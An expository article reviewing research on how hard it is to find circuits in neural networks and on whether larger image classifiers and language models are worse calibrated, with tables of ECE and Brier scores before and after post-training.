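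Researchers who study a network's inner workings usually look for a circuit, a small set of units that reproduces some behaviour on its own. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses many versions of this search in multilayer networks. Finding a circuit below a given size that reproduces the output on even a single input is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. Many of the searches remain hard even if the circuit can be somewhat larger than the smallest, or if the algorithm only has to be probably right. Keeping the network shallow doesn't remove the difficulty.

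A larger network does have more combinations of units to search. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 units out of 1,000, and about a thousand times as many ways to choose 10 out of 2,000.

Less demanding explanations can be easy to find. Adolfi and colleagues define a quasi-minimal circuit as one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one unit known to be essential to it, although it may also contain useless ones. The whole network reproduces the behaviour on a given input and an empty one does not, so removing units in any fixed order must break the behaviour at some point. Repeatedly halving the search range finds such a point in about 20 tests for a network with a million units. The resulting circuit is correct for that input, but it may be far too large for a person to read.

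### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A hardness result of this kind means that no algorithm is fast on every possible network, assuming the standard conjectures. The networks developers actually train may still be easy to explain. Barceló and colleagues proved hardness by translating graph puzzles and arbitrary logical formulas into the weights of specially constructed networks. Training may rarely or never produce such networks, and the researchers list the focus on worst cases as a limitation. They also don't claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. The time it takes to compute an explanation doesn't determine how easy the explanation is to read.

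Adolfi and colleagues argue that the worst-case approach is justified because too little is known about trained networks to support narrower assumptions. They add that experiments already show the problems they would expect, with current methods often identifying different circuits for the same behaviour or finding circuits that fail to reproduce it. These failures fit the theory, but poor search methods would also produce them.

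A larger parameter count does not automatically make a network harder to explain. If someone added a million units to a network and connected them to nothing, the parameter count would rise sharply, but once an analyst noticed that the new units were idle, explaining the network would take no more work than before. Experiments are needed to show whether training leaves large networks with structure that an analyst can exploit.

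*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) shows how much such structure can help, although in a decision tree rather than a neural network. The tree classified handwritten digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values, which makes about 4.3 billion possible inputs. In general, checking whether a model can do without one of its input variables is coNP-complete. But the tree's branches divide the possible inputs into boxes with one prediction each, and comparing the boxes gave an exact answer without checking every possible image. Eleven blocks were enough to preserve every prediction on the 510 distinct test images, but preserving every prediction across all possible inputs required 15.

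## Image classifiers of different sizes

The best-known evidence that larger networks are overconfident comes from image classifiers, as does much of the evidence against that claim. Image classifiers are well suited to studying the question because researchers can train networks of many sizes on the same labelled pictures and check every answer.

### The 2017 experiments

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that the confidence of neural networks was typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared an old design (LeNet) with a modern one (ResNet) on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

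| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 55% | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 72% | 0.165 | 0.013 |

The ResNet was right far more often than LeNet, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Rescaling the outputs with a single temperature removed most of this overconfidence and left the ResNet slightly better calibrated than LeNet.

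These two networks differ in many ways besides size, so Guo and colleagues also tested depth and width separately. They varied the number of layers in ResNets with 64 filters (small pattern detectors) per layer, then the number of filters per layer in ResNets with 14 layers. ECE grew substantially as either number increased.

Two other changes worsened calibration while leaving the parameter count almost the same. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers to make training easier, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Reducing weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worsened the calibration of a 110-layer ResNet. Its calibration kept improving as weight decay increased, well past the point where accuracy was highest. Developers had been cutting weight decay while their networks grew, so comparing older and newer networks mixes the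 effects of size and weight decay.

Guo and colleagues' explanation is that training keeps raising a network's confidence after it has learned to classify its training images, and that this can go further in a larger network. They saw this in a 110-layer ResNet. Late in training, its error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27%, but its loss on them got worse because its probabilities became less reliable.

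Depth alone does not produce this result. Guo and colleagues trained a 152-layer ResNet on about 600,000 pictures of house numbers, and its ECE was 0.004. However, it was wrong on only 2% of images, which leaves little room for overconfidence.

### Size or memorisation

If the explanation is right, the same network should be overconfident when it trains repeatedly on a few images and well calibrated when it always trains on new ones. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a small Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them with a design borrowed from language models. The task was to tell cars from trucks in artificial images drawn from a set of five million. One copy of the network trained on the same 10,000 images 100 times, while another trained for equally long on new images throughout.

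The two copies had the same number of parameters, but only the copy with fresh images stayed well calibrated. The other began well calibrated, then grew overconfident as its error on the training images fell towards zero while its error on new images did not. By the end, its confidence in nearly every answer was close to 100%, and its ECE was close to its error rate, because a network that is certain of everything has an ECE equal to its error rate.

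Carrell and colleagues found a similar pattern across several architectures. ECE on the training images was always near zero, and ECE on new images rose no faster than the gap between the two error rates:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{new}} \lesssim \text{error}_{\text{new}} - \text{error}_{\text{training}}$$

This is an observed regularity, not a theorem, and it has reported exceptions. It sets only an upper limit, so a network with a large gap may be overconfident but isn't necessarily. On this account, extra parameters can hurt calibration by helping a network memorise its training images, and more data or stronger regularisation can counteract that.

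Newer methods have not eliminated the problem. In *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025), Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues note that models which are well calibrated after one pass through a huge dataset tend to lose that calibration during fine-tuning, when developers train them repeatedly on a smaller dataset for a particular task. They split a network's loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of its outputs would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. In an 18-layer ResNet, the two errors were lowest at different points in training, so stopping when the total loss was lowest minimized neither. Berta and colleagues advise training until refinement error is lowest and then correcting the calibration. On this view, the overconfidence found in 2017 was a side effect of better training that developers could have corrected easily.

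### 180 classifiers on ImageNet

By 2021 there were enough new designs to check whether the 2017 trend had continued. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Matthias Minderer and colleagues at Google evaluated 180 classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifiers came from 16 families, each made up of several versions of one design. The models listed in the paper range from 8 million to 937 million parameters.

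The trend did not continue. Vision Transformers and other recent families were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet, a 2012 network with 62 million parameters, even though every Vision Transformer in the study was larger.

Within most families, however, the larger versions were slightly worse calibrated after temperature scaling. In the BiT family, which consists of ResNets, the largest model has 37 times as many parameters as the smallest. Its error rate was 8 percentage points lower, but its ECE was 0.009 higher. The exception was ResNeXt-WSL, a family trained on billions of social media hashtags, in which larger models were both more accurate and better calibrated.

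Model size could not explain the differences in calibration between families. At any given accuracy, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models, and changing a BiT model's size improved either accuracy or calibration but worsened the other. The amount of data used in pretraining, the general training that comes before fine-tuning, did not explain the differences either. The smallest BiT model had an ECE of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million or 300 million images.

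Longer pretraining did affect calibration. It cut the error rate of one mid-sized BiT model from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028. ECE rose by the same 0.009 from the smallest BiT model to the largest, but longer pretraining added no parameters. This suggests that larger models may be slightly worse calibrated because they fit the data more closely, rather than because of their size itself. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture explains the differences between families, because the best-calibrated families did not use convolutions, the sliding filters that ResNets rely on. They did not test this directly.

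On unfamiliar data, where the critics' claim is strongest, the results contradicted it. ImageNet-C contains the ImageNet test pictures with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur and compression artefacts, at five levels of severity. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased, but more slowly in larger models. At high severity, larger models were better calibrated in most families, especially after temperature scaling. On sets of new or unusual pictures, including drawings and sculptures, more accurate models also tended to be better calibrated. The damage in ImageNet-C is artificial, however, and Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that findings under artificial shifts may not hold under more realistic ones, such as a change of medical scanner.

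Temperature scaling matters in these comparisons because a badly calibrated model can look good under shift by accident. One family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was underconfident on ordinary pictures. Damaging the pictures usually makes networks overconfident, so this family's calibration seemed to improve as the pictures got worse. The underconfidence probably came from label smoothing, a training method that sets the target for the right class slightly below 100% and spreads the rest over all the classes. When Minderer and colleagues trained versions of one network with different amounts of smoothing and then applied temperature scaling, the version without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity of damage. If developers use smoothing on the large models and not on the small ones, a difference in training can look like an effect of size. Underconfidence has since become common, and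 *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports it in three newer image models.

### How the number of bins can reverse a result

Differences of 0.009 in ECE are small enough that how ECE is measured matters. Binning hides errors that cancel within a bin, and it also adds error because the share of correct answers in each bin varies by chance.

Even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have a measured ECE above zero, because ECE ignores the direction of each bin's gap, so chance gaps don't cancel out. If the 40,000 test pictures that Minderer and colleagues used are split into 100 equal bins, each bin has 400 pictures. The observed accuracy will then be off by about 2 percentage points on average in a bin where the true accuracy is 50%, and by about 1.2 points where it is 90%. If every bin had a true accuracy of 50%, the model's measured ECE would be about 0.02 with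 100 bins and about 0.008 with 15.

Minderer and colleagues derive the size of the effect for a version of ECE that squares the gaps. Let $A$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. In a bin with $n_b$ pictures, chance adds on average

$$\frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(C) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, C)}{n_b}$$

to the squared gap. The first term is largest at 50% accuracy and shrinks as accuracy approaches 100%. The last term reduces the total when right answers get higher confidence, which is more often the case in accurate models. Chance therefore inflates the ECE of less accurate models most, and using more bins makes this worse.

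The effect was strong enough to reverse the conclusion about whether accuracy helps or harms calibration. Among BiT models of various sizes and training histories, ECE after temperature scaling rose almost linearly with the error rate at some bin counts and fell almost linearly at others. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows that the measured ECE falls as the test set grows, and that this dependence is strongest for well-calibrated models. Newer models are therefore the hardest to rank. Grefsrud and colleagues, who knew the true probabilities in their artificial data, still found ECE a fairly good guide when the test set was large.

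The main results of the 2021 study used 100 bins, which favours accurate models. Larger models still had slightly higher ECE on ordinary pictures. This advantage could partly explain the reversal on damaged pictures, but Minderer and colleagues repeated the analysis with other versions of ECE and the models' relative positions stayed much the same. They also used the Brier score, which needs no bins. Because it depends heavily on accuracy, they predicted each model's score from its error rate and compared how far the actual scores departed from those predictions. The differences between model families were largely the same.

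### When the more accurate model is the cheaper one

A hospital might have to choose between a large model with a lower error rate and a small one with a lower ECE. Minderer and colleagues compared such pairs in selective prediction, where a model answers when its confidence is high and refers the other cases to a person. If a referral costs 1, a wrong answer costs $r$, and the model refers a share $a$ of the cases, the average cost per case is

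$$a + r\,e(a),$$

where $e(a)$ is the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly. The largest BiT model cost less than the smallest at every referral rate up to 70%. In the Vision Transformer pair, the more accurate model cost less at every rate tested.

This result favours large models, but calibration has little effect on it. Both models refer the same share of cases, so the comparison depends only on how many errors each makes in the cases it answers. That number depends on the model's accuracy and on how well it ranks cases by how likely it is to be right, and temperature scaling hardly changes either. Calibration would matter more if the hospital had each model refer every case below 90% confidence, because an overconfident model would then refer too few.

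An accurate classifier can also be poor at ranking its answers by confidence. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) examined 523 ImageNet classifiers. One Vision Transformer was 99% accurate on the 47% of pictures where it was most confident. EfficientNet-V2-XL made so many mistakes among its most confident answers that it could not reach 99% accuracy on any share of the pictures, however small.

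### Very small networks

In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) studied networks small enough for cheap sensors and other devices with little memory. They trained two designs on CIFAR-100: ScaleCNN, a plain convolutional network, and MobileNetV2, which was built for phones. They varied only the width of each design and trained every size five times from different random starting points, for 90 networks in all. The table shows nine of the 18 sizes.

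| Design | Parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleCNN | 22,000 | 42% | 0.013 |
| ScaleCNN | 307,000 | 66% | 0.073 |
| ScaleCNN | 680,000 | 70% | 0.098 |
| ScaleCNN | 1.2 million | 72% | 0.110 |
| ScaleCNN | 4.7 million | 75% | 0.082 |
| MobileNetV2 | 214,000 | 52% | 0.016 |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.4 million | 67% | 0.053 |
| MobileNetV2 | 9.0 million | 70% | 0.059 |
| MobileNetV2 | 19.8 million | 70% | 0.072 |

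In MobileNetV2, ECE rose with size throughout. In ScaleCNN, it rose up to 1.2 million parameters and then fell. Alnemari and colleagues compare this to double descent, but the figures suggest a simpler explanation, that confidence almost stopped rising while accuracy kept improving. The network with 1.2 million parameters had an average confidence of 0.83. The largest network's accuracy and ECE imply an average of about 0.84, if it was still overconfident at nearly every confidence level.

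The smallest ScaleCNN had the lowest ECE of all, though it got most pictures wrong. Alnemari and colleagues call this mainly an artefact, because the network's average confidence, 0.425, happened to be close to its accuracy of 41.7%. A network that has low confidence in all its answers and is often wrong can look well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

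This explanation is only partly convincing. Matching averages alone cannot produce a low ECE, because ECE compares confidence with accuracy in each bin. The network also had some ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, with an average confidence of 0.57 when right and 0.32 when wrong. Its calibration may well be real, and Carrell and colleagues' results suggest that this is because such a small network can memorise little of its training set. Still, the low ECE is a misleading sign of quality, since a user would have to check more than half of the answers.

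Alnemari and colleagues also examined which pictures each network got wrong. They measured the overlap between two networks' errors as the number of pictures both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. The overlap between the smallest and largest ScaleCNN was 0.35, and they conclude that shrinking a network changes which pictures it gets wrong as well as how many.

That figure exaggerates the change, because the small network made so many more errors that the overlap could not have exceeded 0.42. Out of 10,000 test pictures, the small network missed about 5,830 and the large one about 2,470. An overlap of 0.35 means that both missed about 2,150, which is 87% of the large network's errors. On this dataset, the extra parameters mostly removed errors, and the large network failed on only about 320 pictures that the small one got right. By the same arithmetic, retraining the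 small network from another random start made it fail on about 1,000 pictures that it had first got right.

Accuracy improved more on hard classes than on easy ones as the networks grew. On each network's five hardest classes, it rose from 10% in the smallest ScaleCNN to 53% in the largest, while on the five easiest it rose from 78% to 94%. The hard classes included pairs that look alike, such as boys and girls or maples and oaks. A small network can therefore have acceptable overall accuracy but rarely recognise some classes.

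### Comparisons at equal accuracy and at equal size

The last two rows of the MobileNetV2 results are close to a fair test of size, because the data, design and training method stayed the same and accuracy rose by only 0.14 percentage points while the number of parameters more than doubled. ECE rose from 0.059 to 0.072. This supports the critics, but the increase is modest, Alnemari and colleagues give no margin of error for it, and the larger network had 396 parameters for every training image.

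In a comparison across designs, however, the larger network was better calibrated. The ScaleCNN with 680,000 parameters and the MobileNetV2 with 9 million were equally accurate on the same pictures, but the ScaleCNN had an ECE of 0.098 and the MobileNetV2 0.059. Design mattered more here than the 13-fold difference in size.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) evaluated 326 ImageNet classifiers. They compared groups of models with the same average parameter count, and the models trained on a larger dataset had little more than half the calibration error of the others. This seems to conflict with the 2021 finding that more pretraining data made no difference. Both findings could be right if extra data mainly corrects the overall level of confidence, because temperature scaling had already made that correction in the 2021 figures. Across all 326 models, Hesse and colleagues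 found no significant correlation between calibration error and parameter count, though such a varied collection could hide a trend within particular model families.

The study also included B-cos networks, whose designers changed the basic computation to make the networks easier to interpret. These networks had more than three times the calibration error of standard networks of about the same size, so making a network easier to interpret doesn't necessarily make its confidence more trustworthy.

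These comparisons support the claim that more parameters often make a network's uncorrected confidence too high when it trains repeatedly on a limited set of pictures. They do not justify attributing the differences between generations or families of classifiers to size, because those classifiers also differ in design and training. Even within a family, parameter count can be a poor measure of what a network can learn. One Vision Transformer in the 2021 study had slightly fewer parameters than another but cut each image into smaller patches, which took more computation and made it more powerful.

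## Language models of different sizes, before and after post-training

The overconfident image classifiers of 2017 were trained many times over on a limited set of pictures. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of language models watch the loss on unseen text closely and stop training before it rises, while developers of classifiers often continue for as long as the error rate falls. If memorisation makes classifiers overconfident, base models, which have only learned to predict text, should be fairly well calibrated whatever their size. Most of the evidence on short answers supports this, but larger problems appear after post-training.

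### Base models on multiple-choice questions

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that larger language models were usually more accurate and better calibrated, whereas Guo and colleagues had found that larger image classifiers were worse calibrated. The paper's explanation was that the supply of text does not limit the training of language models, so extra parameters help them learn the distribution of text and remember facts.

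*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, provides a cleaner test. It compared four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, all trained on 850 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the larger models did not also have more training text. Each question listed its options by letter, and the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each letter. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of tests, expected calibration error (ECE) fell with model size in almost every case.

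Accuracy also rose with size, which can lower ECE without any change in confidence, so part of the improvement could be an artefact. However, Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across BIG-Bench tasks.

The good calibration depended on the question format. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A model can choose among concrete answers just by comparing them, but to choose "none of the above" it has to judge whether each answer is right by itself. That is closer to what users need when they ask an open question.

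*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) tested models' factual knowledge and again found that the largest models were the best calibrated, for every measure of confidence it used. But the newer Gemma 3 models were less accurate and worse calibrated than the original Gemma family.

### Why predicting text can lead to calibrated answers

Training a base model scores only the probability it assigns to the next token, not its confidence in an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple set out to explain why the answers should be calibrated anyway.

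To measure confidence, they drew 50 answers from a model for each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the samples as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 samples mean Paris, the model answers Paris with 70% confidence.

Suppose a base model assigns 70% probability to its most likely answer on many questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. Moving some probability away from every wording of that answer would lower the model's loss by about 0.02 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. Their result extends theorems by Błasiok and colleagues from classifiers to generated text. If such an adjustment is easy to learn, training should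 already have made it.

The adjustment is easy for a language model only if the model can predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The model writes one token at a time, so making "Paris" less likely overall means changing probabilities from the first token onwards, before there is any answer to adjust. The model does not have to identify the correct answer to do this.

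This condition yields testable predictions. Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, but may lose that calibration when they reason step by step, because the final answer is hard to predict before the reasoning exists. Post-training that optimises something other than the probability of text gives no reason to expect calibration. Only the link between calibration and loss has a complete proof. Weaker theorems and experiments support the rest of the argument.

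More than 650 experiments tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the largest. On mathematics problems, letting base models reason first made them underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the sampled answers.

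Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question. When the add-on predicted this distribution well, the model was well calibrated, which is consistent with the theory.

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with size, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no trend. The two studies measured different things, and part of the improvement may reflect the lettered format, which a small model could have trouble using. Calibration in the Kadavath study also improved when the prompt included a few solved examples, which fits this explanation but doesn't establish it.

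### Errors that build up in long texts

A model can be calibrated on single answers and still go wrong over a page of text. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared how surprising a model finds its own writing with how surprising it finds human writing. A model $\hat p$ is entropy calibrated if the two are equal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{model's text}}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\text{text})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{human text}}\bigl[-\log \hat p(\text{text})\bigr]$$

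The left side is the model's entropy and the right side is its loss. Text tends to be incoherent when its entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

Base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs for up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy per token rose as the models wrote, while the loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. A model is trained to make predictions from text that people wrote, but in use it also predicts from its own output, so one odd word makes the next prediction less reliable and the errors build up.

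A simplified model shows why more training might help so little. Suppose the $i$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, and a generator goes off course whenever it produces a word that it saw only once in training. After training on $m$ words, the chance of producing such a word is proportional to

$$m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

In the dataset of stories, $\alpha$ is about 1.11, so the exponent is about −0.10. Reducing the chance to a tenth would take $10^{10}$ times as much data, because larger samples of text continue to include new rare words. In the programs, where rare items are less common, $\alpha$ is 1.5 and a thousand times as much data would be enough.

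Real models behaved broadly similarly. Cao and colleagues plotted calibration error against parameter count. For text, the exponent was about zero in the older Llama 2 and Pythia families and about −0.13 in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. At −0.13, reducing the error tenfold would need a model about 50 million times larger. For code, the newer families had an exponent of about −0.35, so the same reduction would need a model about 700 times larger. Most of the developers do not publish their training data, so these exponents may not describe the effect of size alone.

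This slow progress is compatible with the results on multiple-choice questions. A multiple-choice test checks one prediction, made after text that people wrote, so the model never has to build on its own mistakes. When a model generates a thousand tokens, small errors compound, and a larger model can be better at each step yet drift at nearly the same rate. *LitCab* (2023) likewise found that, within the LLaMA families, larger models were better calibrated on short answers but not necessarily on long ones.

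The drift is also a form of underconfidence, the opposite of the fault that critics describe. The model's entropy is too high, meaning that it spreads its probability over too many continuations. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, lowered the entropy, but lowered it too much in the largest models. Those models became overconfident in this sense, and their loss on human text rose. Cao and colleagues prove that a procedure could correct the entropy without raising the loss, but it relies on an idealised predictor of future entropy and is not practical.

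### The same model before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with the assistant made from it shows the effect of post-training directly, because the number of parameters hardly changes. Kadavath and colleagues made an early comparison using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated. Training for reward concentrates a model's probability on the responses that earn the most reward, whether or not the evidence justifies that certainty.

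In that case, a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the models' calibration on three different tests. On a question with two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 95% to 76%. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might harm calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 made the contrast between base and post-trained models widely known. The base model's confidence on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy, but matched it much less closely after post-training.

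Nakkiran and colleagues narrowed down which kind of post-training harms calibration. They compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version also trained on example conversations, and a third put through a further stage called direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in each of many pairs. Only the first two were fairly well calibrated. Unlike learning from preferences, learning from example conversations still rewards accurate probabilities for text.

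*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured the change in Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. In one test, confidence was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether an answer was correct. In another, the model stated its confidence as a percentage.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, probability of "true" | ECE, stated percentage |
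|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.191 | 0.348 |
| Instruction-tuned, without chat format | 0.280 | 0.649 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat format | 0.233 | 0.513 |

Even the base model was poorly calibrated here. Judging a proposed answer is evidently harder for it than distributing probability among options. In the last row, the answer appeared as the assistant's own message. When the researchers moved it into the user's message, some of the models they tested matched their base versions or did better. So at least part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that models tend to rate their own answers as more plausible.

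Pressure from a user can make an assistant's confidence even less trustworthy. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions, then sent persuasive messages urging them to reconsider. Between the first and second answers, ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.26 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.10 to 0.15 for Gemma 2 9B. Both models are assistants, so we can't tell from these results whether the base models' calibration would have worsened less.

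Developers who tune their models for test scores also have little reason to correct such overconfidence because, as OpenAI argued in 2025, the usual tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### Learning from a teacher that has the solution

*The Illusion of Certainty*, by researchers at Salesforce, traces some of this overconfidence to a recent training method called on-policy distillation. In the version they study, the same network serves as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question, while the teacher also receives help that no user would supply, such as a worked solution or feedback from a program that checks answers.

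The student first writes its reasoning, an answer and a stated confidence. The teacher, which has the solution, then computes how probable each token of that text is. Training moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at each token. This is useful for the reasoning, because the student learns to favour steps that lead to the right answer.

The same adjustment applies to the tokens that state confidence. With a solution in its prompt, the teacher is almost certain to be right, and it gives a high probability to confidence figures near 100%. The student learns to state those figures too, and it continues to do so when it answers users' questions without a solution in its prompt.

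Put formally, let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering question $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,z)$ the chance of success given extra help $z$. The student should report $\mu(x)$. If the extra information were a random sample, sometimes useful and sometimes misleading, the teacher's confidence would average out to $\mu(x)$ and cause no overall bias. But developers choose help that leads to right answers, so on average

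$$\mathbb{E}_z\bigl[\mu_T(x,z)\bigr] > \mu(x).$$

If the student gets a question right 40% of the time and the teacher gets it right 98% of the time, the student learns to state a confidence close to 98%.

The measurements support only part of this account. Distillation did raise stated confidence. For Qwen3-8B on tasks that use software tools, average confidence rose from 97.1% to 99.6% when the teacher had an expert demonstration. But the paper's own figures show that the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed in all eight comparisons, because accuracy rose more than confidence, although the paper says distillation widened the gap. On science questions, Qwen3-8B's gap fell from 59 percentage points to 48.

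The tool-use model did lose discrimination. The chance that a right answer had strictly higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.40 to 0.09, because nearly all answers now had the same confidence. This measure sometimes improved in other combinations of model and task.

The models were also heavily overconfident before distillation began, so distillation cannot be the original cause. They had already been through instruction tuning.

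*The Illusion of Certainty* calls its main finding a "Scaling Law of Miscalibration". In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, average confidence after distillation was close to 100% at every size. Since average confidence barely differs between these models, one that makes fewer mistakes is also better calibrated. The finding shows that adding parameters did not make these models express more doubt, but it does not show that size makes their calibration worse.

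### How much of a good score is due to confidence

The ConfidenceBench results of ffrench-Constant and colleagues favoured the larger model in each generation, but the larger models were generally more accurate too. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) explains why that matters. Suppose a model states confidence $c$ for every answer and gets a share $a$ right. Its Brier score is

$$c^2 - (2c-1)\,a.$$

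The score improves from 0.41 to 0.17 as accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, even if the model's confidence $c$ stays at 0.9.

A simple correction is to compare each model's Brier score with $a(1-a)$, the score it would get by always stating its accuracy, $a$, as its confidence. If the model scores lower, its confidences carry useful information about which answers are right. The table shows this comparison for some of ffrench-Constant and colleagues' results.

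| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score for constant confidence | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 | 0.070 |
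| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | −0.001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.012 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |

After this correction, size helps much less consistently. The larger Claude and Gemini 3.1 models still do better than the smaller ones, but the order reverses in the GPT-5 family, and Gemini 2.5 Flash does slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. (GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the questions, and refusals are scored as guesses with 25% confidence, so its figure is not strictly comparable.) The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, gained more from stating confidence than any model in the table.

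Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing blindly with 25% confidence. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about two thirds of the questions right but still scored this badly because they were so confident in their wrong answers.

The correction also helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score even though *The Illusion of Certainty* lists Gemini among the advanced systems with severe overconfidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro owed more of its score to accuracy than Claude did. Its confidences improved on using the same confidence for every answer by only half as much as Claude's did, and its smoothed calibration error was about twice as high, at 0.115 against 0.059. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would have a Brier score equal to its error rate, so at 90% accuracy it would score 0.10 and beat every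 model in the test.

The questions also differ. A quarter of those in ConfidenceBench, such as one about the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, can't be answered without direct access to the object or event. The prompt also states that 25 means a random guess, and models tend to give 25 as their confidence on these questions. The science questions in *The Illusion of Certainty* probably give a model fewer signs that it doesn't know the answer.

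Size comparisons can also miss the effect of how much a model reasons before answering. ffrench-Constant and colleagues ran GPT-5 at three settings that differ only in the amount of reasoning. The Brier score was 0.141 at the low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Repeated runs varied enough that even the improvement from low to standard is uncertain.

### A test where accuracy hardly varies

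Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable analyses afterwards. The models' average confidence across all the sets was 88%, and their accuracy was 79%.

One of the sets, LifeEval, is designed to vary only in difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the true probability. Average confidence was 34.2% for the one-year range, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where the true chance was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones, a pattern psychologists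 have long observed in people.

LifeEval also helps separate calibration from accuracy. Even perfect guesses would score only 56.8% on average, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%. Accuracy therefore explains almost none of the differences in ECE among those ten.

| Model | Score | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 53.3% | 63.7% | 0.124 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 54.4% | 57.2% | 0.031 |
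| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 48.4% | 59.9% | 0.142 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (chat) | 53.5% | 72.0% | 0.185 |

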